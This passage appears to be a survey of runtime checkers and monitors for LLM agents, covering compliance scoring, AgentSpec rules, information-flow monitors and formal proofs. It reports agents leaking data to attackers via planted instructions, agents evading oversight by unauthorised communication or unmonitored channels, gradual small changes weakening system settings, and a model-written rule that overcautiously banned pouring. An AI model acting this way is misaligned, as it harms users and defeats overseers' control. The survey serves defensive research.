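Their checker can score a finished run by the share of rules the agent obeyed, with some rules weighted more heavily than others. During a run, it can also add each proposed tool call to the record so far and block the call if it would definitely break a rule. It cannot enforce the citation rule this way, because the agent might still add the citation later, so it checks such rules at the end.

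Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on 12 types of procedure, which required between 2 and 50 tool calls. In one of them, the agent had to fetch a list of numbers, apply one tool to the even numbers and another to the odd ones, and combine the results. Each model did 360 runs without enforcement and 360 with each of two versions of the checker. The lenient version blocked a call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model repeated it. The strict version ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. These are the average compliance scores:

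| Model | No enforcement | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 86.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.3% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.9% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83.1% | 89.1% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87.4% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90.9% | 89.6% | 93.7% |

The lenient checker helped five models and slightly hurt the two that had done best without it. Three models did worse with the strict checker than with no checker, because a model cannot correct a mistake after its run has ended. Stopping a run could do more damage in real use. Elkoussy and Perez warn that an agent stopped halfway through a transaction may leave a system in an inconsistent state.

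Although the lenient checker improved compliance, it raised the share of correct answers by only 1.9 percentage points on average. A model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, and following the procedure doesn't guarantee a correct one. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the tasks correctly with a compliance score of 73.5%, while Qwen3-Next-80B complied more often but answered only 43% correctly.

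These gains may be larger than a checker would achieve in practice. A program generated the rules from a correct run of each task, so a warning could steer the model towards the right sequence. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write the rules without the correct run. The tools also did only simple arithmetic and never failed.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score in training a small model with four billion parameters, which they rewarded for complying with the rules, answering correctly and staying close to the correct sequence of calls. Its compliance rose from 56% to 78% and its correct answers from 13% to 57%. Such training makes a model more likely to follow the rules, but only a checker that runs alongside the agent can stop a particular call.

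### Rules that stop a tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, used simpler rules, each made up of a trigger, a condition and a response. Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. A rule for transfers might be:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Condition: the recipient is not a family member.
- Response: ask the user to confirm.

The software that runs the agent pauses before every action and checks whether the action matches a rule's trigger. A money transfer does, so the software looks up the recipient. If Bob is the user's son, the money goes through, but if he is a new colleague with the same name, the user decides whether to send it. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider.

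In one test, the agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out 79% of the instructions that would make it drop or break something and 69% of those that would damage property. With rules, it carried out no dangerous instructions in any of ten categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the rules might not stop new kinds of danger.

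Wang and colleagues also gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. In two of the 25 categories, the agent's programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. In the others, the agent tried to run 364 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 91%. Most of the programs they missed could leak information through a side channel, such as their timing. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless. The rules had flagged 24 of these for unpacking data unsafely, although the data came from the program itself.

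Every instruction in that test was risky, so it does not show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work. *CARE* (2026) reports the false alarm rate of a program that checks shell commands, the typed commands that control a computer. The program wrongly flagged 1.82% of harmless commands, or 0.91% when a language model judged the commands that the rules had marked as doubtful. Removing the list of known dangerous patterns reduced the rate to 0.30%, but also lowered the share of dangerous commands detected by 15 percentage points.

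These checks are fast. The rules in *AgentSpec* took a few milliseconds to evaluate, while the programming agent took 25 seconds on an average task.

### Rules that look back at what the agent has read

Sending an email may be harmless or may leak a secret, and the call to the email tool may not show which. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor that records which earlier events could have influenced each action. They give the following example:

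1. A user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside company.
2. The agent reads the document, which contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger.
3. The agent reads a confidential file.
4. The agent tries to send an email to an outside address.

The rule blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted and confidential material. The document is labelled "untrusted" and the file "confidential", and anything that depends on either one gets its label, however many steps later. The email in step four therefore has both labels, and the monitor blocks it. Nobody has to work out whether the planted instruction fooled the language model. The monitor treats everything the model has read as a possible influence, so it can also block an email that contains nothing secret.

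Palumbo and colleagues tested the monitor on several systems. In one, a group of agents assessed the side effects of drugs and needed a supervisor's approval before consulting a database of drug labels. In another, agents handled customer service for an airline and a shop. A third test, AgentDojo, planted hostile instructions in the material that an agent read while working.

| Measure | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
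|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised database queries in 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Shop tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

The drug agents gave the right answer in all 15 runs with or without the monitor. In customer service, the monitor improved the results, probably because the agent received the reason an action was blocked and could try again. On airline tasks where the monitor blocked at least one action, the success rate rose by 31 percentage points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro completed slightly fewer airline tasks with the monitor than without it.

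On AgentDojo, the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with the monitor than without it. A stricter policy blocked consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, and under it the agent completed only 33% of ordinary tasks. Which policy is better depends on how much harm a successful attack could do.

Telling the model the rules is much less reliable than using a monitor. In another of these tests, the agent sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. With the monitor, no data leaked. *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested language models on responding to security incidents, reports that adding the same policy text to the prompt raised the share of runs in which Claude broke the policy from 36% to 87%, but lowered GPT's share from 54% to 47%.

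### Taking the symbolic check away

Researchers can measure what a symbolic check contributes by removing it. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system that sets up engineering simulations, where a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits before it reaches a tool. Without the rules, the system produced worse grids for simulating airflow around aircraft. The share of the aircraft's surface where the grid was fine enough to capture the thin layer of air next to the skin fell from 98% to 85%. At one point the paper calls this 13-percentage-point loss a "compliance drop", but it measures grid quality.

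Removing either of two learned components caused a larger drop (23 and 18 points). The figures come from an earlier version with a different grid generator, and GURU also gives language models only a small role. The 13-point drop therefore shows that the rules improved the grids, but it does not measure how often a language model would break rules if nothing checked it.

*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a rule engine with a language model more directly. The language model extracted facts from a text, and then either the rule engine or the model itself drew the conclusion. With the same definitions and prompts, the rule engine scored 9.7 points higher, and almost 20 points higher when the question was whether a patient was eligible for a clinical trial. The rule engine still depended on the model for its facts.

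If compliance depends on the outside check, replacing the language model should make little difference. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) reports that structural designs complied fully with the building code whether DeepSeek V4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced them, though the comparison covered only five cases.

### Code, specifications and proofs

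A program is already in a formal language, so the tools for checking human-written code also work on code from a language model. But an agent can skip those tools unless something makes it use them. Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule that prevented a coding assistant from uploading changes to a shared repository until two scans, one for faults and one for exposed passwords and keys, had covered every recent edit.

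More thorough checks need a specification, and sometimes a model of the program. Writing these used to take the most work. Modelling the Remote Agent's executive, for example, took twelve person-weeks. Language models can now do much of this writing, so more of the human work is checking that the result means what it should.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for their agents. On new cases, the rules caught 87% of the risky programs. They also prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, whereas hand-written rules had prevented them in all eight. The mistakes were easy to understand:

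- To prevent damage from spilled liquids, o1 banned pouring altogether, which also stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.
- To protect important configuration files, it listed the files in its examples and missed similar ones.
- To limit speed in fog or rain, it wrote a rule that applied only in the fast lane.

Models newer than OpenAI's o1, which was released in 2024, probably make fewer such mistakes. But a checker enforces a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. Palumbo and colleagues, who also let a language model translate policies into formal rules, recommend checking that every requirement in the original policy has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that guarantees from enforcement hold only if the policy is correct, and treats reliable translation from ordinary language as an unsolved problem.

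Some requirements are missing from the task description. A customer-service task, for example, may depend on a refund policy that the customer never mentions. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that generates programs to judge whether an agent has done its task. Its agreement score on customer-service dialogues was 0.787, but fell to 0.472 without the component that supplied missing rules. Removing that component made no difference on programming tasks.

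Language models also write proofs that a proof checker such as Lean can verify. Lean checks every step and rejects a faulty proof no matter who wrote it, so engineers have to trust Lean but not the language model. This could remove much of the remaining work. For instance, nobody proved in 1997 that the simplified model of the executive preserved the errors in the original Lisp code. An AI system could now attempt that proof, and a person would not have to follow its steps to rely on the result.

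People still have to choose the right statement to prove. The car from the discussion of backup controllers drives at 10 metres per second, needs 10 metres to stop and checks its distance every tenth of a second. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that brakes whenever the measured distance is below 10 metres, and a language model writes it with a proof that Lean accepts. Even so, the car can hit a wall. If it is 10.4 metres away at one check, it drives on. At the next check it is 9.4 metres away and brakes, but it hits the wall at about 2.4 metres per second.

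The proof is correct, but the threshold should have been 11 metres. "The car never hits the wall" would be a better statement to prove, but the proof requires assumptions about the brakes, the sensor and the time between checks, and someone has to confirm them. The statement and its assumptions are usually much shorter than the program or the proof, so people can at least concentrate on checking those.

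### What the checks cannot reach

A rule needs a condition that a program can evaluate. "Ask before sending money to a stranger" has one, provided the software knows who is a stranger. "Do not deceive the user" does not, because whether a sentence deceives depends on what the agent has reason to believe and what the user will conclude from it. For the belief-based agents of Fisher and his colleagues, one could at least write

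[] (agent tells the user x → B(x))

where B(x) means that the agent believes x, because those agents keep their beliefs in a database. A language model has no such database for a checker to read.

Elkoussy and Perez tried a narrower rule for agents that answer questions about code, requiring every name, file path and number in the answer to appear in the output of a tool the agent had used. This can expose an agent that answers from memory when it was supposed to look something up. But a refusal to answer also passes, since it contains no names or numbers, and so would a misleading selection of true facts. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers as supported, while a language model that judged the same answers accepted 6.4%. The monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues did not check the agent's final reply in AgentDojo, and the few attacks that still had an effect worked through that reply.

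A plan can also pass every check because the agent is wrong about the world. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an error may stay hidden through several steps and cause harm only when the robot later touches something. In *AgentSpec*, a rule lets the household robot pour water only onto listed objects, such as houseplants. If the robot's vision system mistakes a laptop for a houseplant, the rule lets it pour water onto the laptop.

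Several harmless actions can add up to a harmful result. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes an agent that weakens a system's settings through a series of small changes, each of them permitted. To catch this, a checker has to judge the agent's whole history of actions, and the paper warns that the methods for this may themselves rely on probabilities instead of firm rules.

Like a safety kernel, a checker can provide guarantees only about actions that pass through it. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor covers only the channels that its developers connected to it, so a program can bypass it by opening its own network connection. An agent allowed to run scripts can also take many actions within a single permitted call. *ActPlane* (2026) found that guards on tool calls cannot detect many violations that involve the order of events or the flow of data, and proposes enforcing rules about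 these in the operating system. Developers also may not know about every channel. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating with each other without authorisation.
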